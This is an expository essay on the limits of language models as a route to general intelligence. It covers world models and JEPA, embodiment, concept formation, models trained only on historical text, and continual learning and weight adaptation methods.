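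LeCun also argues that predicting discrete symbols fails for continuous, noisy data. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but not to every possible next frame of a video, because even a small colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has more than 10^470,000 possible versions. If a model instead outputs a single best guess, and a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two futures, which shows a faint ball in both places.

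Language models can generate text despite the astronomical number of possible pages because they produce one token at a time, so the number of possible video frames is not a decisive objection. Video generators also break the problem into smaller parts, and they avoid blurring by sampling one possible future instead of averaging over many. The more serious objection is that a model that predicts every pixel has to use capacity on details like the exact position of every leaf in the wind, which are unpredictable and rarely needed.

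### Predicting in a representation space

LeCun's proposed alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). People who imagine a glass falling expect it to break but do not predict the path of each splinter, and a JEPA model is meant to discard detail in the same way. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learns from video as follows:

1. Software hides part of a clip, such as the region where a ball is rolling.
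2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into vectors.
3. A second encoder turns the complete clip into vectors, which serve as the targets.
4. A third network, the predictor, estimates the target vectors for the hidden part.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between estimate and target. It never compares pixels.

The system could make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same vector. To prevent this, training adjusts the first encoder directly but sets the second encoder's weights to a slowly changing running average of the first's.

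To control a robot arm, Meta trained another predictor that also receives the arm's movements, using only 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the goal, the system simulates many sequences of movements, chooses the one whose predicted vectors come closest to the goal's, carries out the first movement and plans again. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms.

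In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of world-model research, 蒋 (2026) reports doubts even among people who work on world models. Randall Balestriero, who has built JEPA models with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information a model keeps is useful. Researchers have not shown that V-JEPA 2's representations are rich enough for planning in open-ended settings. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum doubts that larger world models alone would match the richness of human thought, which also includes hypotheses about causes and other people's minds.

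### Language models with cameras and arms

Most leading language models now train on images as well as text, so the objection that they learn from text alone no longer applies to them. Some also control robots. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started from a model trained on web text and images. Engineers divided each dimension of the robot arm's movement into 256 steps and had the model output the steps as tokens. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. Discrete tokens can therefore control continuous movement, at least for simple tasks, and knowledge from the web carries over to physical tasks.

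Predicting pixels has also had some success. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a world model of the game Minecraft from recordings of human players, then practised inside that model. Obtaining diamonds in a newly generated world takes thousands of actions, and Dreamer 4 did so, but in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. According to the overview by 蒋, its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, said that the model learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space, so the two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests.

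These success rates date from 2023 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best such systems can do now. In June 2026, Li divided world models into "renderers", which produce convincing images, "simulators", which reproduce physical structure, and "planners", which predict what a robot should do. She considered renderers the most commercially viable but unreliable for training robots. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told O'Brien that picking up a coffee mug, which involves geometry, the motion of the hand and contact with the cup, is much more complex than predicting the next word.

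AI models' physical understanding was still uneven in 2025. Alongside V-JEPA 2, Meta released IntPhys 2, a test made of pairs of nearly identical video clips in which one clip breaks a law of physics. People almost always identified that clip, while video models scored close to chance. In the November 2026 maze tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed every maze in which they had to discover from pictures what a switch did. Evidently, neither including images in the training data nor building models specifically for video has closed the gap.

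### Whether general intelligence needs a body

A stronger version of LeCun's position holds that a learner must act, because watching cannot separate causes from coincidences. Someone who only sees that a light comes on when a switch moves cannot rule out that something else controls both, but could find out by pressing the switch. This is a good argument for experiments, but a language model can run experiments without a body. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program is intervening in the same sense, although it learns about software rather than physical objects.

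Human cases also suggest that a mind can develop without a body that can move. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy may never crawl, walk or hold a toy, yet they typically develop normal language and reasoning. But they can still sense the world and direct other people's actions, so their cases do not show that a mind could develop without any contact with the world.

Definitions of AGI limited to cognitive work exclude manual skill, but they can still require physical understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues leave manual skill out, and the "Levels of AGI" framework counts only non-physical tasks. Yet a text-only model could not earn the 20% of the Hendrycks score that comes from visual and auditory processing. Plenty of desk work also concerns physical things. An engineer has to notice on a drawing that nobody could reach a valve with a wrench, and a support worker has to picture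 a customer's leaking boiler. This limit is soft, since developers can add images, video and simulated practice, but current systems have not overcome it. If "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition includes building, nursing and cooking, AGI also needs robots that can do those jobs, whatever kind of model controls them.

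## Forming new concepts

An LLM-based system could have cameras, robot arms and excellent reasoning but still work only with concepts it learned from people. Some researchers expect this. They think a model trained on human writing can combine "force", "mass" and "probability" in endless new ways, but could not have come up with such basic concepts itself.

Forming new concepts is different from grounding, which concerns whether a system's words connect to anything outside language. A student who learns about momentum by playing billiards has a grounded concept but did not invent it. Forming concepts is also different from solving hard problems. Mathematicians could state the Navier–Stokes problem for decades before anyone solved it, so the solution may not have needed any concept they lacked.

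### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier" and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. The philosophical part of the idea comes from Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about consciousness. Together the two works give the following argument.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A concept is what remains when an agent filters out the differences between many experiences, as "red" remains from many red things. | Philosophical |
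| Only a being that has experiences can do this. A program that sorts pictures by colour finds a cluster of similar numbers, not a concept. | Philosophical |
| Symbols have no built-in link to concepts. An experiencing agent, the "mapmaker", has to assign them. | Philosophical |
| Today's models get their concepts from human writing, whose authors have already done this work. | Empirical |
| Today's models have no mechanism for extracting new basic concepts from raw data. | Empirical |

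If all five premises are true, a model might exceed people in speed and memory but never get beyond human concepts. Lerchner supports the third premise by arguing that the same sequence of voltages in a machine could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices, and that the voltages alone don't determine which. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) traces such arguments back to earlier critics, including the philosopher John Searle.

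Even if the philosophical premises are true, they don't limit what a system can do, and Lerchner allows for highly capable AGI as a "non-sentient tool". Lerchner also points out that a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, however accurate it is. But other people use a scientist's concept in the form of a definition, an equation or a prediction, and a simulated scientist would produce those, just as a simulated calculator produces real sums. If such a system wrote down a new law that passed every experimental test, engineers could use the law even if Lerchner denied that the system had a concept.

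The remedy that Genewein and colleagues propose also fits badly with the philosophical premises. They suggest systems that form abstractions directly from sensor data and test them by acting on the world. Lerchner holds that sensors would not help, because a robot's controller still only manipulates symbols that somebody else defined. If the remedy works, forming useful concepts does not require experience, and the barrier is soft. Genewein and colleagues would still expect a delay, the "embodied bottleneck", because someone has to check new concepts against reality, and that means waiting for physical processes such as chemical reactions, as human scientists already do.

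The last premise is too sweeping. The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on planetary positions did develop an internal representation of Newton's force, though only after they gave it a broad hint. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without human games, is a stronger counterexample. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers found concepts in AlphaZero that were new to human experts, then taught them to grandmasters. So a program that presumably experiences nothing can form a concept that people find useful. But AlphaZero is not a language model, and it had exact rules and an unambiguous result for every game. Its success doesn't settle whether a model trained mainly on text can do the same in physics or mathematics.

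### New facts in old terms

Language models can find facts that were not in their training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched test data from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

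Their theory extends the argument about invented birthdays. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which makes sense for birthdays but makes discovery almost impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them makes, on average, one discovery for each false statement. If the chance is 10%, it makes nine false statements for each discovery.

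They also prove that, for a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the share of its output that consists of discoveries is at most about β times the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. If 20% of training statements are of this kind and β = 0.5, the limit is about 10%. In the experiments, training sets with more of these one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries. A high share of one-off facts, which makes a model invent birthdays, therefore also helps it find new materials.

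A new formula is still an arrangement of known elements, so these experiments do not test whether a model can form concepts. The theory does not cover concept formation either, because it starts from a fixed set of possible statements. When mathematicians developed probability theory in the seventeenth century, they made it possible to state things nobody could have stated before.

*EurekaBench* (2026) comes closer. It gives agents 26 long research tasks in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics, and asks them to find the mechanism behind a set of observations. The agents' mechanisms predicted the data better than human scientists' mechanisms did, but supported far fewer of the 306 expert-verified scientific insights. The abstraction barrier, if it exists, could explain this result, but so could agents focusing too much on the accuracy score, which is the explanation *EurekaBench*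 gives. Different instructions or training might correct that focus.

### Models that have read only old books

Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as many tokens as today's models, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but any person from that time would probably have failed too. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, with the help of new instruments and experiments.

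Others have proposed later cutoffs. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested giving an AI everything known before 1911 and seeing whether it produces general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests using text up to 1700 as one measure of progress. By 1911, however, Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had been studying curved spaces for decades. A model that passed Hassabis's test might have done so by combining these ideas. Success using only text up to 1700 would be much better evidence that a model can form new concepts.

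Several groups have trained language models on historical text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their own model, the largest they knew of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's 1936 account of computation. In their first experiment, they showed models of this kind a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one they describe, the model was given a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. Results improved slowly with model size but stayed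 far below those of similar models trained on the web. The experiment tests learning a new idea from examples, which is easier than inventing one.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a project, Machina Mirabilis, that has attempted a version of the relativity test. We would learn little from the failure of any current historical model, though, because these models are weak at much simpler tasks. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several of them, including their own TypewriterLM, on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

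| Model | Training text | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of the gap comes from modern content in the questions. On a broader set of tests, Levine and colleagues found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved talkie's disadvantage. Much of the rest is probably due to the amount and quality of the training data. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens, while a large modern model may learn from 30 trillion. The old text is also full of scanning errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The shortage of text would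 be far worse for the time before Newton, since most of what Luo and colleagues collected dates from the nineteenth century, and the "same vast quantity of tokens" in the thought experiment never existed.

A success would also be hard to interpret because later knowledge leaks into the training text through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions. The 13-billion-weight talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Guarding against leaks makes the models weaker still, because it rules out most of the material that companies use after pretraining. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions using answers made almost entirely of words from the old documents. Neither team trained its model to reason at length, which is how modern models became good at mathematics. A historical model could therefore fail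 to find relativity because it reasons badly, even if it can form new concepts.

Another approach starts with a capable modern model and removes one idea from it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) does this with well-known algorithms, using further training to make the model "unlearn" them. It notes that the resulting model may differ from one that never learned the algorithm. Traces of the algorithm could remain in what the model learned from other text about computing.

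### What the proofs of 2026 contain

Until recently, anyone who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly come up with a new idea. *An Interactive Reading*, a guide to an essay by the mathematician David Bessis, compares such a solution to a cryptographic proof of "genuine conceptual innovation" and asks whether AI has made that proof unreliable.

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Ord argues that proof is neither the last nor the most interesting part of mathematics. Machines took over calculation and then the manipulation of formulas, and are now taking over proof. That leaves asking good questions and opening new fields. Ord points out that there are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach an interesting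 one by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without first generating all the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, partly because there are no good tests.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) offers one possible test. It generates research questions from a collection of papers frozen at a past date and scores them by what the field did over the next five years. This rewards a system for anticipating what researchers will soon ask, but would give no credit for a question fifty years ahead of its time.

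Patel replied to Ord that one could equally say AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem "all without the ability to ask powerful questions". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the missing ability makes AI useless, but Patel still accepts Ord's description of current systems. He agrees that inventing topology matters more to mathematics than settling a particular conjecture, but thinks AI research is different because companies want training methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake. If he is right, systems that cannot form deep new concepts could still help build successors that can.

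It is less clear whether the proofs themselves contain new concepts. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that n points in a plane can form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with far more. Kucharski reports in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* that the mathematician Tim Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". However, Gowers was judging the quality of the result, and Erdős, not the model, had posed the question. Terence Tao has said that AI is pretty good at finding and checking proofs, and according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), large models often supply the crucial ideas. But a crucial idea can be an old technique used in an unexpected place, and Patel describes most of these results that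 way.

Few people have studied AI proofs closely enough to know whether they contain new concepts. In October, Quanta Magazine introduced an article on one AI proof by saying that human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone understanding how it works, so one of the others could contain a new concept that no one has noticed.

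### Recombination in human history

The distinction between recombining concepts and forming new ones is hard to apply to people. In 1644 René Descartes proposed that the total "quantity of motion" in the world, size multiplied by speed, never changes. But if two lumps of clay of size 1, each moving at 3 metres a second, collide head-on and stop, that total falls from 6 to 0. In the 1660s John Wallis and Christiaan Huygens counted motion in opposite directions as positive and negative, which makes the total 3 − 3 = 0 both before and after the collision. Newton then replaced size with mass. Each of them adjusted and combined existing ideas, and the result was momentum, one of the basic concepts of physics.

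Ord's own examples support this. Descartes opened a new field by uniting geometry with arithmetic. Ord also says that someone could have explained the key ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. An AI system that produces nothing comparable in its first few years has not yet done worse than humanity did for most of that time.

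What a concept does is a more useful test of whether it is new than whether it can be defined in older terms. Mathematicians can define nearly all their concepts using sets, so if definability were the test, they would have had almost no new concepts since Cantor. A new concept should simplify the known laws and predict the results of new experiments, and others who learn it should do better, as grandmasters did after learning concepts from AlphaZero.

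Researchers could check this in artificial worlds with hidden laws, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* recommends. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* begins to do this by splitting discovery in physics into four mental moves and testing each in altered worlds. To isolate concept formation, some worlds could run on a hidden quantity that resembles mass or charge, and others on an equally simple one that resembles nothing in human writing. If models did well in the familiar worlds and failed in the strange ones, while people given the same time and data succeeded in both, that would be good evidence for the abstraction barrier. If people failed in the strange worlds too, the barrier would not be specific to machines. Until someone runs such a comparison, the empirical version of the limit remains disputed.

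AGI may not require the ability to add basic concepts to science. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, and hardly any such adult has done this. But ordinary adults form smaller concepts all the time. After a month on the job, a support worker may recognize a kind of complaint that has no name and handle it differently from then on. A language model can also describe such a category, but without stored notes it loses the category when the conversation ends.

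## Learning after training has ended

A language model loses what it works out in a conversation because its weights do not change during use. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, many researchers consider the inability to keep learning a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest.

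### Why companies freeze the weights

A neural network's weights don't have to stay fixed after training. A company could keep training a model on its conversations with users, but as Transformer points out, users could then teach it to be racist. Even well-meant feedback would eventually damage what the model learned before. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests from before the release might no longer be valid. Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to update and store, whereas one set of frozen weights can serve millions of people.

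When a chatbot remembers a user's name, the surrounding software has normally saved it as text and put it back into the context window.

### What fits in the context window

A model can still learn a good deal within one conversation. After seeing a few examples of an invented code, it can often apply the code to new words immediately. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated this "in-context learning" in 2020. The weights stay the same, but the model uses the examples' stored keys and values when it processes later tokens. Several models now accept inputs of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about the length of 25 novels.

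Models do not use all the text in their context equally well. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which output quality typically fell as the context grew. In the paper's own tests on long documents, a small Gemma model sometimes answered better after a program had deleted some of the words. The extra words may have interfered with its answers, or the deletions may have let more of the document fit in its context.

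The usable context of these models was therefore shorter than the nominal one. All of them were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how large the gap is in the leading models of late 2026. Tests of finding one hidden sentence can also overstate how well a model uses a long context, because finding a sentence is easier than combining hundreds of related facts from a large project. Long contexts also take a lot of memory. The Gemma model needed over 12 extra gigabytes to answer a question about 128,000 tokens of text.

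### Why new training damages old skills

Suppose a simple model predicts train fares by adding one weight for the traveller and another if they have a bicycle. It has learned only from travellers with bicycles, who pay €20, and both weights are 10. Developers then train it only on travellers without bicycles, who pay €15. These predictions don't use the bicycle weight, so training raises the traveller weight to 15 and leaves the bicycle weight at 10. The model now predicts €25 for a traveller with a bicycle, although that fare is still €20.

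This is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed in small networks more than 35 years ago. The fare model had enough capacity for both facts, since weights of 15 and 5 give both fares correctly. Training on a mixture of old and new tickets would have found those weights. Developers of language models also mix old data with new, but this adds to the cost of training and requires them to have kept the old data or something like it. Other methods limit how much training can change the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

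Forgetting may be less of a problem in large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that companies train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. It also cites evidence that larger and pretrained networks forget less, and that knowledge which seems lost often survives in a network's internal representations. But *Transformer* mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. The success of training in stages is good evidence that developers can manage forgetting when they plan each stage, but weaker evidence about a system that has to learn from unplanned interactions with its users.

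The same essay sees a bigger gap in cumulative learning. After learning hundreds of concepts, a mathematician learns the next one faster and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they do not reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. (How many examples they need is a separate matter.)

### Byrnes's argument

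Remembering a fact is different from gaining a new way of understanding things. A model can immediately use a fact stored in a database, such as a user's favourite colour. But suppose somebody gave an adult from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asked for a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A person who had never heard of a laser would need years of study before they could use the textbooks, and that study would change their brain.

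Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, uses this distinction to argue that a language model with fixed weights cannot copy the way people learn over long periods. His model of real learning includes human brains, AlphaZero, and the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. The argument has five steps:

1. A real continual learner permanently changes its weights over millions of steps, and the later changes build on the earlier ones.
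2. After imitation training, a language model's weights are frozen. It can represent another learner's progress only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input.
3. To keep improving as the other learner would, the model would have to reproduce that learner's network, and the rules for changing it, inside those activations.
4. No realistic transformer can do this for millions of steps. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs until it found the learner's own algorithm, but real training only finds the best match among the things a transformer can compute.
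5. The only practical way to learn where those steps lead is to carry them out, with weights that really change. A system that does this is running a learning algorithm itself, and has stopped imitating one.

Suppose a transformer observes a deep Q-network improve at the game Breakout over a million moves. Byrnes expects that the transformer could imitate play at the levels it has seen, but would not discover better strategies over the next ten million moves. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate the process of learning in a way that would carry over to an unknown field.

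The fourth step is the disputed one. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many updates it can imitate in sequence. Byrnes says that a chain of thought with 10,000 passes would not change his conclusion.

Byrnes says he is not concluding that language models are dumb or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open how much current models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning, still depend on imitation. In the discussion below the post, he goes further and says that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model with fixed weights to learn continually either.

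### A textbook on linear algebra

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, train the model, and then put a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that the book does not answer directly, or develop the subject further.

Byrnes's reason is that the book's concepts depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v for which Mv = λv, where λ is a number. If M has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and v is (1, 1), then Mv is (3, 3), which is 3v, so v is an eigenvector. To follow this, a reader must already know what a matrix is and how to multiply it by a vector. A student learns these things over several weeks, and a sentence that made no sense on the first day becomes easy. The model has the same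 weights on every pass, so Byrnes thinks it would see the book "with fresh eyes" each time and have to make sense of all the concepts again before it could write one useful token.

Commenters made three main replies.

A model might learn new concepts after training by writing notes in its chain of thought, which removes the fixed limit on the number of sequential steps. While reading a linear algebra textbook, it could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation suited to itself, and use that explanation when it reaches eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing useful explanations and for noticing when one has failed. Byrnes answers that the notes only make the textbook longer. The model must still understand them in each new pass with the same weights, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that never encountered matrices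 in training.

**Stored activations.** The keys and values that a model stores also affect how it processes the next token, much as its weights do. Byrnes's opponent suggests that after a good explanation of matrices, the vectors stored at the final full stop might contain a rich representation of the concept, which later tokens could look up. Byrnes replies that each layer can draw only on the layers below it, even for earlier tokens, so the early layers always start with little understanding. His opponent accepts this limit but thinks the model can get around it well enough by writing tokens.

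Automating AI research may require little new learning. Pretraining has already taught models statistics, optimization and programming, and the field may have enough easy problems left that a system could automate it by combining these ideas. The system could then help design a better learner. Byrnes's post is compatible with this, since it does not rule out superintelligence. Byrnes also says that an agent that completes an eight-hour programming task need not have learned anything, because somebody who had read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining what they already knew. He thinks new learning becomes necessary when a group has to found new fields, as a sealed-off community of human geniuses might over a century.

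The answer about notes does not seem to be a proof, because with enough written steps, some transformer can carry out any computation, including a simulation of a learner whose weights change. Byrnes grants this, but says that a model could run such a simulation without understanding it, and that no practical system would work that way. A literal simulation would be slow. If the learner updated each of its million weights a million times, writing one token per change would take 10¹² tokens, or more than 300 years at 100 tokens a second. But a model might not need to record every weight, just as a student taking notes does not record the state of every synapse. A few pages of well-chosen explanation might be enough. Whether such pages exist, and whether training can teach a model to write and use them, are empirical questions.

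Researchers could answer them by running the linear algebra experiment, preferably on a model that is otherwise good at mathematics. One copy would get the textbook in its context, and another would train on it. If only the second copy could solve new problems, the result would strongly support Byrnes. Nobody had run this experiment when he made his prediction. The closest existing tests use models trained only on old books, but those models reason too poorly for their failures to be strong evidence.

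A test using games would take fewer resources. Several papers claim that transformers trained on records of another program learning a task have learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that they may only have copied the good strategies that appear late in those records. He suggests ending the records before the program has mastered the game, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond the best play in them.

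### Turning documents into weights

Several groups are trying to remove the limit by changing the weights quickly and cheaply. Most of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + αBA.

Here α is a number, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 64,000 weights in total. Developers can therefore store many of these pairs, called "adapters", for one model.

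Doc-to-LoRA makes an adapter from a document so that a language model can answer questions without seeing the document. The model with the adapter has to give each possible answer the same probability that the original model gives it with the document in its context. Ordinary training can produce such an adapter, but it must be repeated for every document. Charakorn and colleagues trained a separate network on many documents to produce the adapter in a single pass. The table shows results on questions that require combining facts from long texts, as a percentage of the original model's score with the text in its context.

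| How the adapter was made | Score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
| Training on 25 other questions | 75% | 465 seconds |

In another test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text. The network had trained on passages of at most 256 tokens, but its adapters preserved the number almost perfectly in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the model's context window.

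The method is impressive as a form of memory, but it is unlikely to answer Byrnes's objection, because the adapter is meant to reproduce what the same model can already do while reading the document. If a model cannot understand linear algebra with the textbook in its context, a model that copies that behaviour perfectly will not understand it either. Developers could repeat the process, having the improved model reread the book and write new exercises. Byrnes agrees that this loop would count as a real learning algorithm, but he expects it not to produce useful new concepts.

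*Internalizer* (2026) extended the idea to a larger model by making adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter, the model predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without one. This does not show that the model could recite the document, let alone reason about it, because its context contained the correct preceding text before each prediction, though nothing else from the document. *vSFT* (2026) uses similar adapters to change an agent's weights after a supervisor tells it in words what to do differently.

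In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights without any training. The model received its graded answers and could run itself to test changes. It also repaired a deliberately damaged copy, restoring over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks it had not seen. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one edit raised the score on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 points. The model had found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from ones that ran out of tokens, and weakened it. The improvement is lasting, but the edit probably removed a bad habit rather than adding mathematical knowledge.

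### Memory at several speeds

Nested Learning, a paper by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes changing the network itself. In a transformer, the activations used in attention change with every token, while the weights stay fixed during use. Nested Learning adds memories that update at rates between these two. Suppose one block of weights changes every hundred tokens, a second every ten thousand and a third every million. The first could adapt quickly to a new topic and soon forget it, while the third would retain useful information for longer. If the fast block lost something, it might recover part of it from a slower one. The researchers combined these memories with a component that learns how to update itself, and called the result Hope.

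Hope did better than standard transformers on several tests, including learning a new language and answering questions about new documents, but its versions had only 0.76 to 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu thinks a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was solving. Hope's tests did not require either. Behrouz said the work might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it.

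### Tests in which the world changes

Most tests of language models use a fixed set of questions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead compared eight ways of updating a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a series of changing tasks. Two methods improved the written instructions without changing the weights. Others trained the weights on examples, used reinforcement learning, or compressed the context. Another method, self-distillation, trained the model on new material while keeping it close to its own earlier predictions.

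| What changed | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three | Rewritten instructions helped greatly with finance, but the gain almost vanished after biology |
| Facts on Wikipedia, over four monthly versions | Reinforcement learning picked up changes without losing unchanged facts | Self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
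| Company reports, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, from a start of around 50% | Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions did worse on later years |

No method did well on everything. For example, rewriting the instructions worked best for learning new Wikipedia facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The best method therefore depends on whether a system needs to add a skill, correct a belief or notice a slow trend. People have to do all three, often without being told which is needed.

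The study also tested agents on chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A larger model, with 32 billion weights, kept a file of advice from earlier attempts, which raised its success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Before training, the 8-billion-weight model could not complete any chain of three or more steps. After training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Neither the advice file nor the training prevented the decline on longer chains.

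These results are weak evidence about the limits of leading systems, because Qwen3-8B is small, the researchers switched off its extended reasoning, and a stronger model would presumably write more useful notes. The results are better evidence that preventing forgetting and learning new things are separate problems, since the same method could be the best at one and among the worst at the other.

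### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field was wrong to separate training from use. He says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "all learning is continual" and that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need updating. If they are right, pretraining on human text cannot be the foundation of general intelligence, however much text is used.

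Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. He developed the algorithm with Shibhansh Dohare and other colleagues to solve a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks gradually gets worse at learning new ones. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of photograph apart. With ordinary training, accuracy on the current task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th task, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers.

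Continual backpropagation adds one operation to ordinary training, which is to occasionally reset a few of the network's least useful units. It scores each unit by how active the unit has been and how strongly it influences the next layer, then gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero so that they do not disturb the network's output at first, and they are protected from another reset until they have had time to become useful. After thousands of tasks, networks trained this way still learned new ones well.

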